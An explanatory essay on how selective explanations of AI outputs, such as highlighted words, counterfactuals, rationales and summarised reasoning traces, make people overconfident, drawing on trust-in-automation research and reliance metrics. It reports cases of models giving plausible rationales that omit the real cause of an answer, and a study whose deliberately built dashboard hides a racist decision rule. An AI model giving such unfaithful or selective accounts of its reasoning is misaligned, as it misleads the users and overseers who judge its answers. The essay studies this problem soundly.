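# How selective explanations create overconfidence in AI systems, and which safeguards help

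## What an explanation of an AI system is, and how it could mislead

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it produced a particular output or how it works in general. The account may come from the system itself, a separate program or the company behind the system. People use these accounts to judge how good a system is, but every account leaves something out. A *selective explanation* presents some of the true or available reasons, cases or methods and omits others. *Overconfidence* here means that a person is more confident in a system than its record of right answers supports. It does not refer to the system's confidence in itself.

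A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows how an explanation might mislead. Users told chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was about 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. MotorBiscuit's *The Viral Car Wash Test Is Exposing a Hilarious Blind Spot* reports that ChatGPT, given a distance of 40 metres, answered "definitely walk" and listed its reasons. It said that walking takes about thirty seconds, starting the car burns more fuel than moving it that far, cold starts wear the engine, and a walker doesn't have to re-park. It ended by advising the user to walk there and drive back after the wash. Most of these reasons are sound, but the list omits the deciding fact that the car has to be at the car wash. In Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" on a single try, with nearly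 identical reasons.

Anyone who owns a car can spot this gap, but a reader asking about tax or medication often could not spot a similar one. They would see only a confident answer and some sensible points in its favour. They could not tell from the text whether those points played any part in producing the answer, or how often the system gets such questions right. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive". The preference changed with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for a coffee shop, where the customer doesn't need to bring a car. The need to have the car there shifted the preference by a roughly constant amount but did not reduce the effect of distance. Six of the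 seven models favoured walking at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving, but only because it started from a weaker leaning towards walking; its preference depended on distance in the same way. So even if that model had given the right reason with its right answer, a reader could have come away with a false picture of it.

The missing fact was probably available to the model. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible condition, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Models that had gone along with a request could often state the obstacle when asked about it without the surrounding task.

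### Forms of explanation

The oldest form in wide use highlights the parts of an input that mattered most. In an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a program predicts that a patient has flu, and the display marks "sneeze" and "headache" as counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. Their method, LIME, needs no access to the program's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with some of the words or symptoms removed, and records the program's prediction for every copy. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

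L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original program, π measures closeness to the input, L is the mismatch between f and g near that input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any g that uses more than a chosen number of words. The omission is thus part of the method's definition. *Fidelity* is the name for how often such a stand-in gives the same predictions as the original.

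A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year but would have granted it at £45,000. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision. A different career might also have changed the result, for example, so someone has to choose which counterfactuals the applicant gets. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several, because the applicant may not be able to make the smallest change that would alter the decision.

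Some explanations consist of examples. A program that classifies photographs of skin might show a doctor three earlier photographs that resemble the new one, with their diagnoses.

Written rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences, as ChatGPT's list about the car wash did. When a language model writes a rationale for its own output, researchers call it a self-explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that produce the answer before the rationale, systems that produce the rationale first, and systems that learn to generate both together. When the answer comes first, the rationale is a *post-hoc explanation*, written too late to have contributed to the answer.

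A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked how many apples John has left after giving away two of his five might first write out the starting number and the subtraction. Users of the leading commercial systems seldom see this text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the visible thinking text is a summary and never the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI notes in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models do not offer the raw text. A reader of a summary therefore sees a selection from the trace, and the trace itself may be an incomplete account of the model's computation.

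Developers also publish documents about whole models, often called model cards or system cards. These might report a model's test scores and warn that it performs worse in some languages.

### One output or a whole system

Most of these forms explain a single output, and specialists call them *local*. A *global* explanation, such as a model card, describes the system as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar distinction between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once people use it. They also warn that a feature which matters for one input may not matter for the model's behavior overall. A variant of the car wash question from Li and colleagues shows the difference. In it, the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. A model that takes into account where the car needs to be will now answer "walk", while a model with a fixed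 habit of answering "drive" will still answer "drive". Both models answer "drive" to the original question, and a good rationale for that answer would not show which kind of model produced it.

The field's founders hoped that explanations would help readers form a sound view of a system from its outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that a doctor who sees which symptoms drove a prediction can use medical knowledge to reject it when the symptoms make no sense. Their best illustration is a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. That figure made the program look good, but highlighting showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and are unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the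 atheism group.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on explainable AI in May 2017 with the same ambition. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a user who at first wonders when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it, and who later knows all three. Knowing these things goes well beyond understanding one output.

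### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether an explanation can do this depends partly on two properties that are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a case in which a language model judged whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. With the answer options in one order, the model chose "plausible" and wrote that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it chose "implausible" and wrote that midfielders like Silva do not usually take them. Each rationale sounds convincing on its own, but neither mentions the order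 of the options.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong, if it accurately describes the reasoning behind the mistake. Such an explanation may be the most useful of all, since it lets a reader find the error.

Researchers disagree about how faithful self-explanations are. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt them because a language model generates its rationale by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends them, counting an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, the self-explanations of 18 models were informative, more so than explanations written by other, stronger models. The paper also classes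 5 to 15% of the self-explanations as highly misleading. The two positions are partly compatible, since a rationale can help people predict what a model will do without being a record of its computation.

An explanation's faithfulness does not determine whether it helps its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting reflects nothing about the computation, but users would still do better with it, because they would find the punctuation unconvincing and reject the output. An explanation helps people decide whether to accept an answer to the extent that it looks different when the answer is wrong.

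### The argument in four premises

The case that selective explanations create overconfidence runs as follows.

1. Every explanation is a selection.
2. The selection often does not depend on whether the system is right or competent.
3. Readers treat the selection as representative.
4. Their confidence therefore rises further than the system's record warrants.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that an explanation approximates a model's reasoning and so must lose information. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Refuting the premise would require a complete explanation that a person could still take in, which is possible for some very small systems. A lender that follows five rules can print all five, though the applicant would still not learn how often people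 approved under those rules repay their loans. Leaving things out is not in itself a fault. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Selective Explanations* that people rarely give every cause when they explain an event to one another. A full list would often be too long to use.

Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and a little probability shows why. Write the odds that an answer is right as the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees an explanation E should revise those odds like this:

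odds after E = odds before E × P(E if right) / P(E if wrong)

A hypothetical AI system is right 70% of the time and gives a tidy rationale for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The rationale is therefore no evidence that an answer is right, and a reader's confidence should stay at 70%. If the system still gave a rationale for 95% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, seeing a rationale should raise the reader's confidence to about 85%. A reader who wrongly assumes the 40% rate will be about 15 percentage points too confident, even if every sentence in the rationale is true. Deliberate cherry-picking can make rationales about as common for wrong answers as for right ones. A model that writes fluently about everything can have the same effect, even if nobody intends to mislead.

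Premise 2 would be false if readers could notice differences between explanations of right outputs and explanations of wrong ones. The newsgroup program is one such case, because the highlighted header words looked odd to anyone who read them. The word "often" in the premise allows for such exceptions. The premise may hold for fluent written rationales but not for highlighted words, or for lay readers but not for experts in the subject.

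Premise 3 is about readers, who may treat chosen evidence as if it were a representative sample. Psychologists and economists call this *selection neglect*. Readers can do it with reasons, as when they take four good points for walking as a fair survey of the question, or with cases, as when they take a few successful demonstrations as the usual result. The premise would be false if readers asked what the explainer had left out and lowered their confidence by about the right amount. It would also be false if they gave explanations no weight, or if they suspected every explainer and discounted too heavily.

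Premise 4 does not follow from the others alone, because it also depends on how confident the reader is at the start. Someone with too little confidence in a good system may end up closer to the warranted level after reading a one-sided explanation. To test the premise, researchers would compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the output, and check both groups' confidence against how often the system is right on the cases in question. The premise fails if the explanation leaves confidence unchanged, raises it only for correct outputs, or raises it no further than the system's record supports. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a rise in confidence may not necessarily change what people do.

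## Trust, reliance and warranted confidence

Psychologists separated trust from reliance well before chatbots came into wide use, while studying pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who worked with automatic systems. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. *Reliance* is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or following advice.

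Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See explain this with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill can change the behaviour while trust stays the same.

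People trust automation both too much and too little. Lee and See recall the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), notes that both errors are common.

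In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these errors, and later researchers adopted their terms. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation. A third term, *abuse*, refers to designers or managers automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people who do it.

Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which become frequent when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of checks on healthy equipment. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, about ten alarms out of eleven will be false. *Warranted confidence* is confidence that matches how often a system is right on the cases in question. For this alarm it is 99% over all checks but about 9% when it sounds, so an operator has good reason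 to doubt it then.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The idea of measuring trust against a machine's real abilities goes back to Muir (1987). *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes her notion of calibrated trust as a state in which a user's trust exactly matches the system's capabilities and actual performance. Such a user would neither misuse nor disuse the system. Lee and See use *overtrust* for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and *distrust* for trust that falls short of them. They also count Muir's later laboratory work among the evidence that researchers can measure trust consistently.

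A user's trust can be calibrated on average and still leave them badly informed, so Lee and See add two properties. *Resolution* is how precisely a user's trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in a system's capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment in its operation.

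An assistant might get 90% of arithmetic questions right but only 30% of questions about local history. If a user asks equal numbers of each and expects it to be right 60% of the time on both subjects, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution, so she will underestimate its accuracy in arithmetic and overestimate it in local history.

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones. A user who has learned that the system is weak on history can discriminate to some extent. A user who could also tell which of its answers to sums are wrong would discriminate better. Explanations of single outputs should help with this finer task, because each one accompanies the answer the user has to judge.

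Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what a system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most explanations of AI outputs describe process, but warranted confidence depends on performance. People can infer performance from process, as when an engineer who understands an algorithm estimates how well it will do. Lee and See expected designs that supported such inferences to make trust more appropriate, but warned that making the information available would not be enough. A selective explanation makes the inference risky because the reader estimates performance from a partial and possibly inaccurate account of the process.

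### Complacency and automation bias

Inattention is one cause of misuse. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on *complacency* (inadequate monitoring of an automatic system) and *automation bias* (a tendency to let an automatic aid replace one's own search for information). Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey combined them in a single model in which attention plays a part in both.

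A classic experiment on automation bias tested 80 undergraduates on a simulated flight display. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and published the experiment with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, students had to press a button in response to 100 events on the gauges and map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

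Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. Skitka calls it an *omission error* when people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. Students with the aid also made *commission errors* by following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed each one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

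Even so, students scored higher overall with the aid. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students who had it gave 83.03 correct responses on average, against 71.85 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.67 and 83.68. The aid thus led to about eleven more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six more errors on the twelve where it failed. Reporting only the total score or only the added errors would have hidden one of these effects.

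Skitka's group then tested ways to reduce these errors with 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Giving a student a partner had no effect on either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each displayed instruction, or telling students in training that they must check every instruction. Training that described both errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions. These students could check the aid by looking at another part of the screen. Checking a chatbot's answer about tax takes much more effort, because the reader usually has no accurate source at hand.

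### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error often follows a mistake that the user has seen. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. This *algorithm aversion* can lead people to reject an imperfect algorithm even when it is better than the alternative. In other experiments, however, Logg and colleagues found that advice from an algorithm influenced people more than advice from a person did, an effect they named *algorithm appreciation*.

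Both results make sense if people begin well disposed towards a machine and turn against it when they see it fail. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with language models. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The main comparison was between a model that had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation and one that had always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of inaccuracy.

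Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the helpful model 38%. Participants could see the full conversation, including all the model's arguments, but did not adjust to its record. Algorithm aversion may therefore give little protection in ordinary chatbot use, where people often never learn whether an answer was right. In another of the experiments, which did include feedback, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

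People's reliance on an AI system also depends on how they judge their own ability. He and colleagues gave 249 people logical reasoning problems with advice from an AI system, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the system too little. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. However, participants who had initially underrated themselves relied on the system less appropriately after the tutorial and performed worse. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made them feel superior to the system. A person's reliance can therefore become less appropriate even when the system and the person's knowledge of it stay the same.

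### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Researchers often measure trust by asking users how much they trust a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes *perceived trust*, which users report, from *demonstrated trust*, which researchers observe in users' behavior. The link between the two can be weak. In an experiment on fact-checking with AI advice, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated trust and their tendency to follow the advice, which means stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the system.

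Measured trust and reliance differ partly because a trust questionnaire typically yields one rating for a whole system, while reliance consists of many separate decisions. The user who expects 60% accuracy from the imaginary assistant might give it the same rating as someone who accepts all its sums and ignores its answers about history.

Distrust can also lead people to check an answer and then accept it. In the fact-checking experiment, participants with lower trust made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Counting how often people agree with a system doesn't distinguish those who checked an answer and found it sound from those who accepted it without checking, although only the first group could have caught an error.

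People may also use a system for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews and think-aloud sessions with students who relied heavily on AI systems despite doubting them because of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The students trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking for help, which greater trust in the experts would not remove.

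On a questionnaire, the students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet in the simulator they followed nearly two thirds of its wrong instructions. Their stated trust was a poor guide to their reliance, and general attitudes towards automation are no better. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

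People's trust ratings may rise or stay the same after an explanation, but neither result establishes whether they will accept more wrong answers. Some researchers measure both trust and acceptance of wrong answers. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) did so for a system that was right half the time.

### Counting acceptances

Reliance is hard to measure. The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer agrees with the system's, but this doesn't show whether the advice was right or whether the person would have given the same answer without it. In their review of research on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or switching. Of the 729 results their search returned, 22 papers met all their conditions, and even those had no agreed set of measures.

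Researchers learn more by recording how often people accept the system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. In the invented example below, readers judge a system's answers with and without an explanation. A judgment counts as correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
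| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 50% | 80% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 30 points | 15 points |
| Correct judgments if the system is right 80% of the time | 74% | 80% |
| Correct judgments if the system is right 50% of the time | 65% | 57.5% |

If the system is right with probability p, and readers accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

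correct judgments = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

When the system is right 80% of the time, the explanation raises correct judgments from 74% to 80%. When the system is right 50% of the time, the explanation lowers them from 65% to 57.5%. Readers behave the same way in both cases, and only the system's accuracy differs. Setting the two columns equal gives a break-even accuracy of two thirds. People who test this explanation will therefore conclude that it helps if their system is more accurate than that, and that it harms if their system is less accurate.

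The improvement with the better system only brings readers to 80% accuracy, which they could match by accepting every answer unread. The explanation has made them more accepting, which helps when most answers are right, but no better at finding the wrong ones. The gap between their two acceptance rates has halved.

Researchers combine such figures in several ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report reliance on good and bad outputs separately, add the two components, take their ratio or treat them as two dimensions of one measure. Others measure only whether a person and a system together do better than the person alone. The choice of measure can determine whether an explanation appears helpful or harmful. In the example, the rates of overreliance and under-reliance add up to 70 points without the explanation and 85 with it,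 so the explanation appears harmful whatever the system's accuracy. Comparing correct judgments on the better system makes the same explanation appear helpful. Researchers therefore need to report overreliance, under-reliance and discrimination separately, along with the accuracy of the system they tested.

The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is a rough measure of how well readers tell them apart, because it has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, corrects for this. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of quality, that these impressions follow one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, and that the reader accepts anything above some threshold. The distance between the curves, d′, is 0.84 without the explanation and 0.80 with it. On those assumptions,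 readers distinguish right from wrong answers almost as well as before, and the explanation has mainly lowered their threshold. The remedy would then be to make readers more demanding. If d′ had fallen sharply, they would need help recognizing wrong answers.

### How much to rely, and on which answers

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction and criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. That definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with an AI system does better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, the person seems to rely on the system too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance.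 The definition also treats every acceptance of wrong advice as equally serious, whether the person's own judgment was slightly or much more likely to be right than the system's.

Guo and colleagues start from cases where the person and the system disagree, since nobody can tell whom a person followed when both gave the same answer. They define the level of reliance as

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

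The appropriate level is the one that an ideal decision-maker would choose. This imaginary person sees the case and both answers, knows how often each party is right in cases like it, and picks the answer with the better expected result. Four scores then locate an actual person's performance:

- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always following the system or always following oneself, whichever is better.
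- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the ideal decision-maker's score if she must accept the system's answer as often as the actual person did, but may choose the best cases in which to do so.
- B is the actual person's score.

The most that anyone can gain from combining the two sources is Δ = R − R₀, and the losses are shares of that gain:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

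discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

For example, the assistant that is good at arithmetic and bad at local history might disagree with a user on 100 two-choice questions, 50 in each subject. It is right on 45 of the arithmetic questions and 15 of the history questions. Always following the assistant gives 60 correct answers, so R₀ is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the assistant on arithmetic and her own answers on history, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 correct.

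The actual user accepts 40 of the assistant's arithmetic answers and 20 of its history answers, choosing at random within each subject, and can expect 64 correct answers. Her level of reliance is 60%, and the ideal level is 50%. If she chose her 60 answers well, she would accept all 50 in arithmetic and 10 in history, and could expect 76 correct answers. She therefore loses 4 of the 20 available points by relying too much and 12 by relying on the wrong answers. Advice to trust the assistant less would address only the 4-point loss.

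Even the ideal decision-maker gets 20 of these questions wrong. Under the usual definition, she over-relied on the assistant for the five arithmetic questions it got wrong and under-relied on it for the 15 history questions it got right. She could not have done better with the information she had, so these labels wrongly attribute her bad luck to poor judgment.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school entrance questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no improvement because participants relied on the system too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants accepted more advice than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Accepting advice on the wrong questions reduced it much more, and none of the explanations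 significantly lessened that loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations might help more if they indicated where the system is likely to be right. Methods such as LIME describe only how the system reached its decision.

The two losses also followed different patterns in two other experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, people looked for fake hotel reviews with help from a classifier. Telling them the classifier's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review did, but the reliance loss was similar. In one by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the system's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the system's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

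The framework requires researchers to know what each person would have answered alone, and it covers only a choice between that answer and the system's. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes that the ideal decision-maker could foresee the outcomes in the data, so it gives an upper limit on her score and probably exaggerates the discrimination loss. A second calculation, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. Discrimination loss can result from misjudging the system or from misjudging oneself, as the overconfident participants in He and colleagues' experiment did.

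Guo and colleagues note that an explanation derived from the input and the system's answer contains no information beyond them, so it would never change what the theory's ideal decision-maker does, since she already knows how often the system is right in cases of that kind. Real people do not know this and cannot examine everything in the input, so an explanation can help them by drawing attention to the parts that bear on whether the answer is right.

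## Selection that helps a reader and selection that misleads

Explainers can leave information out at several points, and a dashboard from one experiment illustrates most of them. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a deliberately bad system that the researchers built to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The system predicts failure for Black men and success for everyone else, and uses no other information. The researchers designed the dashboard to explain these predictions. Everything on it is accurate, but none of the 83 participants, who saw all or part of it, fully worked out the rule.

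Next to each prediction, the dashboard's designers chose to show three similar candidates from the training data with their real exam results, but not the system's own predictions for them. This omission helps to hide the fact that the system predicts failure for every Black man. The screen also lists every feature in the data, such as grades, which easily gives readers the false impression that the system uses them all. Correll and colleagues reported overall accuracy but left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the system's use of race and gender. To make the program sound impressive, they called it an "AI system" and named the prestigious university where it was developed.

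Here the designers made every choice, as a company would for its own product. Algorithms can also make these choices. LIME selects words, and a companion algorithm selects cases that together cover the most important features. A chatbot that explains its own answer chooses both the reasons and the wording. A provider can also combine these arrangements, for example by limiting which reasons an algorithm may use.

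Selection can mislead readers even without bad intent. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can come from technical limits and human biases. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that even explanations that follow the field's best practice can deceive people.

### Why people leave things out

People usually have good reasons for leaving causes out of their explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. One of his examples is a story from experiments by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in which a Mr Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The story takes only a few paragraphs,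 but its causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes, more than anyone asking why Mr Jones died would want to hear.

People tend to pick causes that are unusual and new to the listener. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but faulty seals are a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes causes like oxygen as "backgrounded", meaning real but irrelevant to what the listener wants to know. In an experiment Miller describes, people explained why a student named George had assaulted someone at school. They gave different causes depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the fight.

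A complete explanation of a modern AI system would be too long for any reader to use. Even BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, has about 110 million adjustable numbers, and fully explaining one of its answers would mean listing every calculation behind it.

Irrelevant detail can also weaken the effect of useful facts. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People who also received irrelevant details about him made less extreme predictions. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random. People seem to assume that speakers mention only what matters, as the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation require.

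Shorter explanations are not always better, though. Miller also reports a study by Kulesza and colleagues of a program that recommended songs. Users understood the program best when its explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to follow. They least liked explanations that were accurate but incomplete, and asked for clarification more often when given them.

Human explainers have social aims as well. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes how people work out an explanation from how they manage the impression it makes. A speaker may want to pass on knowledge, make someone look irrational or win the listener's trust, and can do so through wording alone. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests the speaker agrees with her, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open.

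An AI system that imitated human explanations might also imitate the ways they persuade. Lai and colleagues point out that people seldom explain things to help a listener find flaws in the explainer. Users need that help when they decide whether to accept a system's answer.

### Greying out irrelevant words

Lai and colleagues nevertheless found that selection could help readers catch a system's mistakes. They trained a version of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using only 200 reviews so that it would make errors. It classified 85.2% of test reviews correctly. For each prediction, LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most, in blue if they pointed to a positive review and in red if negative. Some of these words, such as "this" and "to", made no sense as evidence.

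To filter out highlighted words that people would consider irrelevant, the researchers first asked people which words in ten sample reviews were relevant to the judgment. They then trained a second, much simpler model on the answers to predict which highlighted words in new reviews people would consider relevant. The display greyed out the rest, so readers could still see that the AI had used those words, but the colours no longer drew attention to them.

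The first experiment had 118 participants in three groups. The first group saw the ordinary highlighting. The second wrote down the words they considered important in the sample reviews, and the third agreed or disagreed with the words the AI had highlighted. The second and third groups then saw explanations filtered according to their own answers. Everyone judged the same 20 new reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

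The filtering had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. Participants who wrote down their own words did slightly worse than the others, though this could be chance. They supplied only about 11 different words each, compared with about 52 in the group that reacted to the AI's choices, and their most frequent choices were all words of praise. With so little input, the filter sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best".

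In the second experiment, 161 new participants gave no input. The filter instead followed the majority view of those who had reacted to the AI's choices in the first experiment. Half the participants judged reviews drawn at random for each person, again with the AI wrong half the time. In this group, the filter reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%.

These figures imply that acceptance of the AI's right answers also rose slightly, from 93.6% to 95.1%. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers therefore widened from about 49 to 64 percentage points, so readers had become better at telling them apart, not just more sceptical. If they behaved the same way at the AI's normal error rate, they would judge about 91% of reviews correctly with the filter and 88% without it, compared with 85% if they accepted every answer unread.

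The improvement probably came from the words that stayed in colour. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the words highlighted in the ordinary display supported the correct answer, compared with 43.5% of the words still in colour after filtering.

The other half of the participants judged the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment, and the filter again brought them no significant improvement. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the set of reviews, because the mistakes in the first experiment were concentrated on two of them. This is plausible, but it leaves only one comparison of about 80 people as evidence of a benefit. Neither experiment included a group without explanations, so the results show that filtering improved a cluttered explanation, but not that a filtered explanation is better than none.

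Giving input affected participants' opinions more than their decisions. In the first experiment, participants who gave input rated the AI as more useful and found the task more demanding. They also worked slightly faster, but not significantly so. None of these differences appeared in the second experiment, where the filter used other people's input. Lai and colleagues therefore attribute the higher ratings and any gain in speed to practice with the task and a sense of control over the explanations. Overreliance must have fallen for another reason, because the participants whose overreliance fell had given no input.

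### Hiding race and gender

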